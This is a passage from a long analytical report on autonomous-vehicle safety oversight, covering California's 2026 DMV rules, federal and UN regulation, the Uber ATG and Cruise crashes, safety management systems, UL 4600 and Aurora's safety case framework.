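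The DMV will also receive some evidence that developers do not produce. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see an automated vehicle break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). If a company reports few violations but the police issue it many notices, the DMV will have a reason to investigate.

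The weakest part of the scheme is that a developer must describe to the DMV how its evidence supports the safety case, but does not have to submit all the evidence. The DMV explained that the full material may be "highly technical and voluminous". Covington expects the DMV to evaluate the substance of safety cases, with outside experts if it wishes. The DMV can request more evidence, but a reviewer who reads a well-written summary may not know which test result to ask for.

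The DMV also withdrew a proposal that developers send in a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change. They must now submit one with each application, including those to renew a permit every two years or to make any of seven listed operational changes, and whenever the DMV asks. Software can change many times in two years, so unless the DMV asks for updates, it could be relying on an argument about a system that no longer exists.

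The DMV has the legal power to audit a safety case, because it can request information, hire experts and refuse a permit. Whether it will do so depends on its staff and budget. It also has wide discretion, since the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" that a deployment must avoid. This lets officials respond to hazards nobody foresaw, but it gives developers little idea of how much evidence is enough. The rules may also change, because the California Teamsters have promised to challenge them in court.

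### Federal bills

Congress could override much of this. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would set national rules for vehicles with an ADS. It would also pre-empt state laws on automated vehicles, according to *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The draft that preceded the bill included a safety-case requirement. A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, Fox News, 2026).

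Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the draft bill did not require developers to submit their safety cases routinely to NHTSA or the Department of Transportation, Smart Cities Dive reported. If the final text does not require this either, the bill could replace a state authority that reads safety cases with a federal one that might see them only after something had gone wrong.

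The business case for a single national framework is reasonable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) argues that the bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules and make the Department of Transportation complete overdue rulemaking. A truck that crosses five states should not need five different safety cases. But this is an argument for having one competent reviewer, which Congress could provide by requiring developers to file with NHTSA and paying for the staff to read the filings.

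The bill had not become law by mid-June 2026, when Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the House committee would reach agreement. A separate framework for automated trucks and other commercial vehicles had advanced further through Congress. In May, another House committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the transport funding bill that contained it.

### Britain and the United Nations

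Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the authorities stronger powers to check evidence. A company needs authorisation before its vehicle may legally drive itself, and it remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. Officials can demand information, and the Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find the causes, not to assign blame. It is an offence to withhold safety information or give false safety information, and the penalties rise if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A company that withheld information would therefore struggle to defend itself by saying that officials failed to ask the right question in a meeting. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how vigorously officials will use these powers.

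In June 2026, the United Nations adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, the second of which sets out how authorities approve vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS). Both rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system (SMS), its safety case and monitoring in service, as Japan's representative explained in a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. The SMS must be audited. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, which UN News lists among the main requirements. Otherwise, a simulator that models pedestrians badly can show an unsafe vehicle passing thousands of tests.

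An audit of ATG in early 2018 would have found that the company had no safety management system. At Cruise, an auditor could have confirmed that a process for finding hazards existed without noticing that it had missed the danger of moving after a collision. To catch that, the auditor would have had to trace specific hazards through to the test results.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes adopting the rules through national law. That would be awkward in the United States, which relies on self-certification. If NHTSA adopted the rules, it would have to decide who would audit companies and what would happen to a company that failed.

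### Are the developers' objections sound?

Developers argue that reporting is expensive, and the DMV cut requirements for that reason several times while drafting its 2026 rules. Some of the cuts were sensible. A list of every local road that a truck might use would soon have been out of date, and separate permits for remote assistants would have created a lot of paperwork because these staff often change jobs.

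The DMV was less wise to drop the requirement to explain what caused each hard-braking event. Without the cause, a regulator cannot tell whether a car braked to avoid a child or a shadow. Explaining thousands of events would take a lot of labour, but the DMV could ask for the recordings of 100 chosen at random. If all 100 were justified, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of all the events were unjustified. A developer could prepare 100 recordings in a few days, and it would have to keep good records of every event because it would not know in advance which ones the DMV would choose.

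Confidentiality is a better reason to keep material from competitors than from regulators, since the DMV's outside experts must sign confidentiality terms and state law protects trade secrets. The public received redacted versions of the companies' quarterly reports to the CPUC. Cruise had followed the proper procedure for claiming confidentiality, but Los Angeles and San Francisco complained that they could not use the data. The CPUC approved the expansion while it put off ruling on the confidentiality claims. Regulators could avoid this by deciding in advance that counts of crashes, stops and miles are always public, so that companies could claim confidentiality only for design details.

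The argument about expertise is the strongest of the three. Few public agencies employ engineers who can judge a learned driving system, and an official who misunderstands the evidence may block a safe vehicle or approve a dangerous one. Hiring outside experts helps, but most people with the right knowledge have worked for a developer or hope to, so agencies will need rules on conflicts of interest.

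Still, a CPUC analyst did not need that kind of expertise to go through the city's 92 emergency calls and ask Cruise for its record of each stop. Checking on ATG's operators did not require it either.

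## Who had the authority to stop unsafe driving?

Managers at Uber ATG could check on their operators or take cars off the road without a regulator's permission. Five days before Elaine Herzberg died, one of them urged ATG's leaders to park most of the fleet. The day after the San Francisco crash, safety staff at Cruise asked whether to ground every car. At both companies, the executives with the authority to decide were also responsible for putting more cars on the road.

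### The four parts of a safety management system

The usual model of a safety management system (SMS) comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration divides it into policy, risk management, assurance and promotion, and the NTSB judged ATG against those four parts.

| Part | Purpose | What ATG had before the crash | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods, duties and structure | Rules for operators, but no safety plan or safety division; the head of operations doubled as safety manager | A safety manager with no other job, and a plan stating who decides when to stop |
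| Risk management | Determines whether existing safeguards are enough | Too few backups for software that ATG knew to be immature | A written assessment before removing an operator or switching off Volvo's braking |
| Assurance | Checks continually that the safeguards work | Cameras in the cars, whose footage managers rarely watched | Random video reviews on a fixed schedule, with a log |
| Promotion | Trains staff and keeps them informed | Three weeks of training; phone and disciplinary rules inside a general booklet | Rules that each operator signs, refresher courses and a known way to raise concerns |

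ATG could have checked whether its operators were watching the road without much staff time. It had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Watching ten random minutes of video per operator each week would have taken about 42 hours in total, or less than three hours per supervisor. If Rafaela Vasquez's last drive was typical of her, an average ten-minute sample would have shown her looking down for more than three minutes.

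Vasquez's supervisor told investigators that he had never reviewed a video of her at work, according to Wired. Another supervisor said that managers did not watch operators in real time because they didn't want them to feel spied on. In late 2017 ATG gave Vasquez a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road.

### From two operators to one

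Until autumn 2017, ATG put two people in each test car. The one in the driver's seat watched the road and called out cyclists, pedestrians and stop signs. The other, the "event tagger", confirmed on a laptop that the software had detected them and noted anything unusual.

ATG merged the two jobs in September and October, after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. It told the NTSB the change was an operational decision that let it run more cars. Fortune reported that Cruise was among the companies that used two people.

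ATG was under pressure to drive more miles. Former employees told Wired that leaders wanted operators to "crush miles", and by late 2017 Uber was boasting of 84,000 a week. Some staff heard that the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more driving, though Uber says cost was not a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said that a solo driver would normally test only more mature software. The switch to solo operators made all his colleagues in training "very uneasy", but Uber went ahead with it.

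The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the work, but one person now had to do both jobs and sometimes look away from the road to use it. The second operator could also spot hazards, and their presence had reminded the first operator what the job was.

As a rough estimate of what ATG lost by removing the second operator, suppose one person looks away a third of the time. If two people each do so independently, both are looking away only a ninth of the time. Real crews are less reliable than this because both people get bored on the same dull roads, and ATG's tagger also had a laptop to look at.

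A passenger in Tempe would also have had little time to give a warning. The car came out of the bend 3.9 seconds before impact. Vasquez began to steer about a second after she looked up, and the car needed about as much road to stop as it covered in 1.1 seconds at the speed it was going. If she had braked as quickly as she steered, a passenger would have had about 1.8 seconds to notice Herzberg and shout.

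A second operator probably helped most by keeping the first off the phone. Two operators whom ATG fired for taking photographs at work told Wired that they would never have done so with a colleague in the car. One of them, Adam Caplinger, took his photograph on his first day alone. He reported himself, and managers then showed him footage of himself still typing after the car moved off, which he did not remember doing.

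### Why people stop watching

Automation complacency gets worse as automation improves. People are worse at detecting failures in a system that rarely fails, according to research the NTSB reviewed on air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

In one of the experiments it cites, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simulation while an automated monitor checked for faults. When the monitor's reliability stayed constant, after about 20 minutes the volunteers became much worse at catching the faults it missed. They did better when its reliability kept changing. When watching for faults was their only task, they caught them well either way. ATG gave the tagger's work to the person watching the road, which moved its operators toward the conditions in which complacency appeared.

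The laboratory results warrant some caution, because a volunteer at a screen has less at stake than someone in a moving car. But Google had already seen the same inattention on real roads. In 2013 it let employees commute in its self-driving cars on condition that they watched the road. Wired reported that they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google ended the trial within weeks. It decided to aim for cars that needed no human supervision, which removes this problem but requires far better software.

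ATG required operators to take a break of 20 to 40 minutes after at most four and a half hours of driving, and a poster in the garage warned them about phones. But ATG had no comprehensive policy on vigilance and fatigue, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. A month before the crash, it sent supervisors a memo saying that tired operators could go home without penalty. That helps operators who know they are tired, but operators may not notice that their attention has drifted, and Caplinger didn't notice.

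### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, emailed ATG's head, Eric Meyhofer, and its vice president of software. Five other executives and lawyers also received the email, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018), which published the text that December. Miller warned that the software was dangerous, that operators lacked proper training, and that ATG kept some operators on despite repeated mistakes.

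His examples, MyJoyOnline reported, included a car that had driven along a pavement for several metres and another that avoided a crash only because a vehicle in the next lane swerved. He said a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. "We shouldn't be hitting things ..." he wrote. He also complained that senior managers left the logs of such incidents unread for days or weeks.

Miller's figures are much worse than the record ATG gave the NTSB. At 84,000 miles a week, one collision every 15,000 miles would mean five or six a week. ATG's record listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in 18 months, or about two a month. Most likely, ATG listed only those that happened during autonomous driving, while Miller also counted scrapes that happened while a person was driving. If so, the operators ATG relied on as its main safeguard caused many of the collisions.

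An Uber manager proposed cutting the fleet by up to 85 per cent, stopping tests after every accident, and reviewing even minor incidents immediately. He also wanted to put a second operator back in each car and give everyone, including the operators, the power to ground the fleet, according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018).

Vasquez was still driving alone on 18 March. Miller was about to leave for another job when he wrote about his concerns, and Gizmodo reported that 15 former and five current employees corroborated his account. Uber reportedly discussed his concerns in its internal safety review after the crash (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*).

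Some of Miller's proposals needed no preparation. An 85 per cent cut would have left six of the 40 Volvos running in Tempe, and ATG could have put two operators in each from its existing staff. ATG was also able to stop testing quickly, as it did at every site the day after the crash. In fairness to the recipients of Miller's email, five days is not long to retrain hundreds of operators, and large companies receive many alarming emails. The reported parts of his email also contain nothing about pedestrians crossing mid-block.

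The people who received the email could have acted on it that afternoon. But Meyhofer ran the programme that Miller wanted to shrink, and ATG had no independent safety manager to take up the warning. Under a working safety management system, someone without a stake in how many miles the cars drove would have had to answer the email by a deadline and record the reasons for their decision.

### What ATG changed after the crash

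ATG commissioned an outside review and did its own. It put someone with long experience in safety management in charge of its new safety department and hired an aviation safety specialist to run operational safety. It also moved the operational safety and training teams from the operations department to the safety department. This move may have mattered more than the new job titles, because the operations department wanted more cars on the road and had also been in charge of training when Barentine's colleagues were worried about solo driving.

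ATG also made each operator sign the phone and disciplinary rules separately. The new in-car cameras alerted supervisors as well as operators, so checks no longer depended on whether a manager had time to do them.

The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the most lasting benefit, but it wrote only that ATG's plans and new oversight began to address the deficiencies. This caution seems right, because ATG did not expect to complete its SMS until 2024. It was also testing on a single mile of road in Pittsburgh, so the new department had not yet had to resist pressure to drive 84,000 miles a week.

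Under the new "concern reporting" scheme, any employee could request a suspension of testing, but somebody else still had to grant it. Miller had wanted every employee to be able to ground the fleet directly. That would have produced some needless stops, but these do little harm to a test programme, since the cars carry no paying passengers and testing can resume the next day.

ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* quoted the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying, "Safety starts at the top." Yet Wired found that some employees were surprised that no leader had lost a job over the crash. ATG laid off nearly 300 people in Tempe, and the separation package included a non-disclosure agreement.

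### Who could ground Cruise's fleet?

At 12:40 pm on 3 October 2023, Cruise's engineering and safety teams told senior leaders that the car had dragged the pedestrian. They asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a "hot fix", a rapid, targeted engineering change to help the cars detect pedestrians underneath them or outside the area very close to the car. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify a shutdown given the cars' overall driving and safety record, according to the Quinn Emanuel review that Cruise filed.

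Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for another three weeks. Fortune reported that Cruise withdrew them nationwide only after California's DMV suspended its permits.

There is a case for the decision to keep the cars running. Cruise later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the fleet drove half a million miles in those three weeks, the chance of another such collision was between 0.5 and 5 per cent. Grounding the cars would also have left passengers without rides.

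But Vogt and West did not have that estimate, because Cruise began its risk assessment only on 23 October. They relied instead on the fleet's overall record. The engineers had found that a car could drive off with a person underneath it, and millions of miles without a collision could not show how often a car would do so after hitting someone. Instead of grounding the fleet or carrying on as before, the two executives could have put safety operators back in the cars until the fix was ready, though this would have suspended the driverless service.

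On 3 October the two executives most responsible for Cruise's expansion decided whether its cars should keep driving. GM could have overruled them. It owned about 79 per cent of Cruise but largely let the company run itself, Quinn Emanuel found. GM had promised in its annual report for 2022 that "safety will continue to be the gating metric" as Cruise expanded.

Interviewees recalled Vogt also insisting that nothing go to the media without his approval. Yet that evening Cruise stopped holding its crisis meetings. Some employees proposed that a smaller group keep meeting about the crash, and the chief legal officer supported the idea, but nobody set up the group.

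Quinn Emanuel's review quoted one Cruise employee's text that "our leaders have failed us", but it left out the company's safety processes, and Exponent's review left out Cruise's safety culture. Neither review therefore establishes whether engineers at Cruise could normally delay a release, or what happened to those who tried.

Luu says that much of what the lawyers called unconscionable is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. Even if that is true, it is a poor defence for a company whose cars can run people over. But it suggests that replacing a few executives would not be enough, since new ones from the same industry might bring the same habits.

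Vogt and other senior executives had left Cruise by January 2024, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Cruise appointed a chief safety officer that year, which gave safety a clear place among the company's leaders. But GM closed the robotaxi business before Cruise resumed driverless service, so the new officer never had to decide whether to take a driverless fleet off the road against a chief executive's wishes.

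### Four tests of real authority

Outsiders can learn little about a person's authority from their job title. They can learn more by asking whether the person has access to the board, can halt operations, and controls release criteria, and whether people who object are protected.

| Test | Uber ATG before the crash | Cruise in October 2023 | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the board | No dedicated safety manager to have it | Safety staff took the question of grounding to senior executives | Minutes of meetings between directors and the head of safety without the chief executive |
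| Power to halt | Operators could take over their own car; leaders controlled the fleet | The chief executive and chief operating officer, who declined | A log of every request to stop, with the decision and the time it took |
| Control of release criteria | ATG moved to single operators despite the trainers' unease | GM promised a safety gate; executives judged the data after the crash | Limits set before testing, and a signed reason for each exception |
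| Protection for dissent | Miller wrote as he was leaving; another manager took his worries to the police | Staff raised grounding openly, without success | What later happened to the careers of people who objected |

Of the four, the power to halt matters most in the first hours after a crash. A board meets too rarely to decide whether cars should go out that night. The head of safety should be able to stop the fleet alone, but restarting it should require agreement from both safety and operations. Some stops will be unnecessary, but the company can measure what they cost and resume driving the next day, while it cannot undo an injury.

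An independent head of safety can also be wrong, or too cautious to let a useful service grow. Access to the board helps here too, because a chief executive who disagrees can make the case to the directors and have the reasons recorded.

### What disclosures and audits leave out

Federal safety self-assessments do not require developers to address any of these powers. A developer can cover all twelve subjects in NHTSA's format without naming the person who has the authority to stop the fleet.

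Zoox paused all its driverless operations in May 2025 after an e-scooter rider fell beside one of its robotaxis. The pause is good evidence that the company could halt its fleet and was willing to, but it doesn't show who made the decision, or whether the head of safety could have made it over the chief executive's objection.

The new UN regulation requires an outside audit of the safety management system (SMS). Auditors can confirm that the head of safety meets with the board, read the log of requests to stop, and compare the video reviews the company promised with its records. At ATG, that last check would have quickly exposed the problem, because the company kept records only when it found an infraction.

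Auditors will still struggle to interpret a year without requests to halt driving, which may mean that nothing went wrong or that staff thought asking was pointless. Confidential interviews help, though people who fear for their jobs may still hold back. An auditor could also submit a staged safety warning without notice and time the response.

An audit also cannot show how executives will behave when stopping is expensive. Before the October 2023 crash, an auditor at Cruise would have found a detailed playbook for the company's most serious incidents, with roles for senior leaders and a separate phase for stabilising the scene. One employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned the playbook after the crash because it was "too manually intensive". The auditor would have had to watch staff try to use it in a realistic drill to discover this in advance.

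## What do the safety case frameworks of Uber ATG and Aurora establish?

The safety case frameworks of Uber ATG and Aurora show what each company believed it had to prove before its vehicles could drive on public roads. Such a framework is a published structure of claims, usually without the evidence, so it cannot show that the company proved them. ATG published its framework on 16 July 2019, sixteen months after its car killed Elaine Herzberg. The truck developer Aurora agreed to buy ATG in December 2020 and published its own framework in 2021. In 2025, Aurora used a safety case built from that framework to justify running driverless trucks in Texas.

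### How to read the diagrams

Both companies set out their claims in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which grew out of Tim Kelly's doctoral research at the University of York. Users in universities and industry maintain its rules. The current third version, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), defines an argument as "a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim".

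A GSN diagram shows each claim, or "goal", in a rectangle. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains why the goals beneath it are enough to support the goal above. A circle points to a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Other shapes hold assumptions and context, such as the operational design domain (ODD). A small diamond under a goal means the goal still lacks support.

Strategies are often the most useful part of a GSN diagram for a critic. Suppose the top goal is that a car stops for people who cross mid-block, and the strategy is to argue separately that detection, prediction and braking work. A reviewer can object that this leaves out the connections between the stages, which is where ATG's software lost track of Herzberg. If the diagram shows only goals, the reviewer has to guess why the author thought the lower goals were enough to support the top one. The GSN standard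 lists such "leaps of faith" among the common errors. Its third version added a way to show objections in the diagram, so a challenge can stay beside the claim until someone answers it.

### What conformance with UL 4600 means

GSN only governs how to draw an argument, while UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, covers what the argument for a vehicle without human supervision should address. In April 2018, shortly after the Tempe crash, the head of Edge Case Research, a safety company, gave a talk at an Underwriters Laboratories event, and the two organisations then began work on the standard, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Koopman was the lead technical contributor. The panel of 31 experts that approved the text included members from ATG, Aurora, the US Department of Transportation and the Center for Auto Safety.

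The first edition of UL 4600 came out on 1 April 2020 and ran to 281 pages. Each clause contains a requirement and a list of "prompt elements", things the developer should consider, graded from mandatory to recommended. These prompts include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. A developer can skip prompts that don't apply to its vehicle. The third edition, from March 2023, added examples for trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

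UL 4600 contains no driving test, and Underwriters Laboratories (2020) said at publication that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and does not cover road testing or acceptable levels of risk. A developer could therefore conform while choosing a risk threshold that most people would reject, if it argued for the threshold in the required way. The scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

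To conform to ANSI/UL 4600, a company assesses its own safety case and then has an independent assessor, who may be an employee, check it. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while the substantive technical review relies on experts within the development team. The company gets no certificate and need not publish anything. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room" when the assessor signs off.

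Internal assessment has a practical justification: outside assessors would need months to understand a complex system, and companies would resist showing it to them. But an assessor whose salary depends on the launch is in much the same position as the ATG managers who received Robbie Miller's warning. A claim of conformance is more credible when the company names an outside assessor and publishes the findings.

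UL 4600 also does not cover how well a human supervises the vehicle, because the standard assumes that nobody is supervising. The NTSB listed inadequate supervision first among the failures in the Tempe crash. A test programme with safety operators therefore needs a separate argument for them, and the two companies' frameworks go further than the standard on this point.

### ATG's framework

The five branches of ATG's framework first appeared as five principles in its November 2018 safety report, which was organised around them and set concrete goals for each. In *Uber ATG Safety Report*, Koopman (2018) praised the report as perhaps the most thorough of its kind so far, but found nothing in it that looked like a formal safety case. He wanted ATG to publish a high-level version of one and have outsiders evaluate it. By June 2019 ATG was developing a safety case to show that it met the principles,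 according to slides by Kenner (2019) in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*.

The framework that followed in July met the first half of Koopman's request. Quartz reported that it began with the claim that the company's "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads" and worked down to more specific claims. ATG let anyone copy and modify the framework, and hoped the whole industry would adopt it. Nat Beuse, ATG's head of safety and a former NHTSA official, said the industry could keep certifying itself without "relying on the government to give a stamp of approval".

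That summer ATG also asked the research organisation RAND for help understanding how to establish that automated vehicles are acceptably safe, according to RAND's *Safe Enough*. ATG was right to ask, but the request means that it published its top claim while still working out what would count as proof.

Engineers on a system safety mailing list noticed this gap within a week. Thomas (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, objected that ATG had published only goals and had not addressed the difficult questions of what level of safety it was aiming for and how it would prove that its cars had reached it. He wanted ATG to work through one difficult goal in full. Hunter (2019), in the same discussion, pointed out that ATG had published only the first layers, but agreed that the strategies and context were missing.

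Hunter also found a substantive problem. One cybersecurity claim said that over-the-air updates would shorten the time a car stayed vulnerable, and he replied that an update can itself threaten safe operation. Publication allowed an engineer with no connection to ATG to identify a hazard the claim might create.

### What Aurora kept

Aurora kept the structure of ATG's framework, and Beuse became Aurora's chief safety officer. The top claim is the same apart from the company's name, and the five branches have the same names. At least one lower-level claim is also identical, G4.3, which reads "Potential harm from cyber intrusion is appropriately mitigated". Aurora's public text stops one level above the claim about updates that Hunter criticised in ATG's version. The main change was that Aurora meant its framework to cover trucks as well as passenger cars, and it described the framework as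 the first to do so.

The Chinese electronics journal 电子技术应用 reprinted the claims in English and Chinese in *Aurora自动驾驶安全案例框架* (2021). The table gives the number of claims in each branch of that version, including the top claim.

| Branch | What Aurora claims | Published claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | 184 |
| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when something breaks | 15 |
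| Continuously improving | The company evaluates and resolves every safety problem it identifies that poses an unreasonable risk | 26 |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 27 |
| Trustworthy | The company itself deserves trust | 19 |

The fifth branch supports the other four. Aurora argues there that claims about the vehicle are more likely to be accurate if the company making them has a sound safety culture and is subject to outside scrutiny. This is sensible after the Tempe crash, where the weakness was largely organisational.

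None of the 271 claims contains a number. Aurora says its fault detection is "acceptably high", unplanned stops are "sufficiently" rare, and potentially harmful events stay below "a target metric(s)" it does not state. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a framework meant for several vehicles, because a truck on a motorway and a taxi in a city need different figures. But an outsider cannot show that any of these claims is false until Aurora supplies the figures. The claims also come with little reasoning, as the framework includes only seven written strategies.

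### One branch from top to bottom

The claims about safety operators go deeper than most. In slightly shortened form, one line of them runs:

1. Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads.
2. The vehicle is acceptably safe during normal operation (G1).
3. The company operates it according to its operational concept (G1.4).
4. During testing, operators enforce that concept and reduce the risk to an acceptable level (G1.4.1).
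5. The operator is alert and attentive to the road (G1.4.1.9).
6. A monitoring system alerts the operator to inattention (G1.4.1.9.1).

The public document stops at the sixth line. Below that line, a safety case would need two types of evidence, which Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* calls product and process evidence. Product evidence concerns the system itself. For the monitoring system, it would include how long an operator can look away before the alarm sounds, and how often the alarm fails for people in sunglasses or in low sun. Process evidence shows that the company produced those results properly, for instance that someone outside the development team chose the test drives.

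If Aurora claimed that the alarm catches at least 99 per cent of long glances away from the road, it would need about 300 recorded glances without a miss to support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were exactly 99 per cent, the chance of *n* catches in a row would be 0.99^n, which falls below 5 per cent at about 300. Aurora might record that many long glances in one shift on the road.

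Even perfect results would not fully support the fifth line. An alarm can alert operators who look away, but it does not make them attentive, and operators who hear it often may learn to glance up and then down again. The company would also need to measure how long people watched the road after an alarm, and how quickly they took over when engineers staged a fault. It would have to explain in a written strategy why these results together show attentiveness. Aurora has not published such a strategy for this claim.

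### Would the claims have exposed the earlier failures?

ATG had no published safety case framework when its vehicle crashed in Tempe, and Cruise did not use Aurora's. Aurora's claims can still be applied to both cases by asking whether requiring evidence for each claim beforehand would have uncovered the failures.

| Failure | Relevant claims | Evidence to demand | Probably exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
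| ATG's one-second hold on emergency braking | System latency is acceptable (G1.2.3.7); analysis justifies every threshold in the safety requirements (G1.2.1.3.10) | Time from detecting an emergency to reaching full permitted braking; the analysis behind the one-second figure | Yes, if the measurement includes deliberate delays |
| ATG's weak oversight of operators | The operator is attentive (G1.4.1.9); the company continually evaluates operators (G1.4.1.10.2) | A log of video reviews and the share of time each operator looked away | Yes |
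| Cruise's movement after the collision | The system works appropriately during and after a collision (G4.1.2); the vehicle detects a collision (G4.1.4) | Tests with a dummy underneath the car | Only if someone thought of that test |
| Cruise's incomplete disclosure | The company gives outsiders verifiable evidence (G5.1.3); others review and audit it (G5.1.4) | A rehearsal in which staff report a staged crash and auditors compare the report with the vehicle's log | Probably not |

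Operator oversight is the clearest case, because ATG had no log of routine video reviews to hand over.

A reviewer could more easily have missed the braking delay. An engineer asked about latency might have measured only how fast the computers ran and left out action suppression, since ATG had chosen that delay and did not consider it a fault. If the reviewer had asked for the total time, it would have been about 2.4 seconds when the car braked to its limit, with one second of waiting and 1.4 seconds for the braking force to build up. The claim about thresholds is more useful here because it would have required a written justification for each limit. ATG might have had one, but a reviewer could then have asked what the analysis assumed about inattentive operators.

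Cruise might well have met the collision claims. Its car detected the impact in San Francisco, which satisfied G4.1.4. The car also had to work "appropriately" afterwards, and Cruise thought that pulling over was appropriate. Aurora's framework also includes a claim that manoeuvres to reach a minimal risk condition are low in risk, but that claim is in the fail-safe branch and concerns responses to faults. The Cruise car had no fault when it pulled forward. Neither branch specifically addressed this danger, so the claims alone would not have led anyone to it. Aurora claims elsewhere to have thoroughly identified the hazards of operating its vehicles, but whoever checks that claim has to think of hazards that the developer missed.

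The disclosure claims are the weakest of the four. They concern reports, advisory boards and audits, none of which requires a company to tell a regulator everything it knows on the morning after a crash. Aurora claims that it documents its incident response procedures and trains its vehicle operators to follow them, but Cruise also had a detailed incident response playbook and abandoned it. Even a rehearsal is an imperfect check, since staff may be more candid about a staged crash than a real one. A more useful claim would be that the company tells regulators about every movement of the vehicle after an impact, whether or not they ask.

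### Aurora's driverless launch

According to Aurora, its safety case framework consists of hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of supporting evidence. The company builds each safety case by selecting the claims that apply to a given vehicle and use, which it calls tailoring, and then collecting evidence for them. It "closes" the case when every claim has evidence that the company accepts.

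By early 2025 Aurora had closed several safety cases for trucks with an operator aboard. For driverless trucks it dropped the claims about operators and added others. Beuse (2025), in *Aurora Informational Report*, wrote in January that only a few claims remained. That did not necessarily mean little work remained, because the last claims to close may be the hardest. In March, Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the company as "on the verge" of closing the case for its first route, between Dallas and Houston.

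Aurora closed its safety case and began regular driverless deliveries that spring. According to Aurora, its trucks had driven just over 1,200 miles without a driver when it announced the service. Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* reported that they had previously hauled more than 10,000 loads over 3 million miles in a four-year pilot. Neither distance is long enough to show much about the risk of fatal crashes, so the decision had to rest mainly on the safety case, which the public could not read.

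Aurora's public document was the Driverless Safety Report, the fourth edition of its Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment. It follows the five branches and contains some useful engineering detail. For example, Aurora says that its long-range lidar tracks objects more than 450 metres away and, at highway speeds, detects them nearly nine seconds earlier than conventional lidar. At 75 mph, the top speed in its ODD, a truck covers about 300 metres in nine seconds, so conventional lidar would first detect an object at roughly 150 metres. A loaded truck that brakes at 3 metres per second squared after a one-second delay needs about 220 metres to stop from that speed. Aurora's argument for highway speeds therefore depends on the range of its lidar, unless its cameras or radar can detect the same objects as far away.

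Besides range, that argument depends on how often the software recognises a person or a fallen tyre at 250 metres at night, and how long it takes to start braking. The report's sections on sensing and planning explain what the components do, but give no such rates. Aurora also says that it combines learned driving behaviour with fixed rules, which it calls "invariants", such as stopping at red lights. A reviewer can test whether the system follows these rules, but most hazards on a motorway have no rule as clear as the one for red lights.

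Aurora itself decided that its safety case was closed. No federal agency had to approve it, and Texas did not then require a permit for driverless trucks. Aurora has a safety advisory board, and its framework includes claims about independent reviews and audits. These safeguards are worthwhile, but readers would learn more from the reviewers' objections and Aurora's answers than from knowing that a review took place.

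Within weeks of the launch, Aurora moved a human observer into the driver's seat. Paccar, the parent company of the truck maker Peterbilt, had asked for this because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora said its safety case showed the observer was unnecessary, and that the automated system would still do all the driving. Paccar may have been worried about its liability or about the parts themselves. If the parts were the problem, the request bears directly on the safety case, which has to cover the truck as well as the software that drives it. Outsiders could not judge which company was right because the evidence was unpublished. The episode showed that a supplier with a stake in the vehicle could get a person back into the driver's seat when no regulator had required one.

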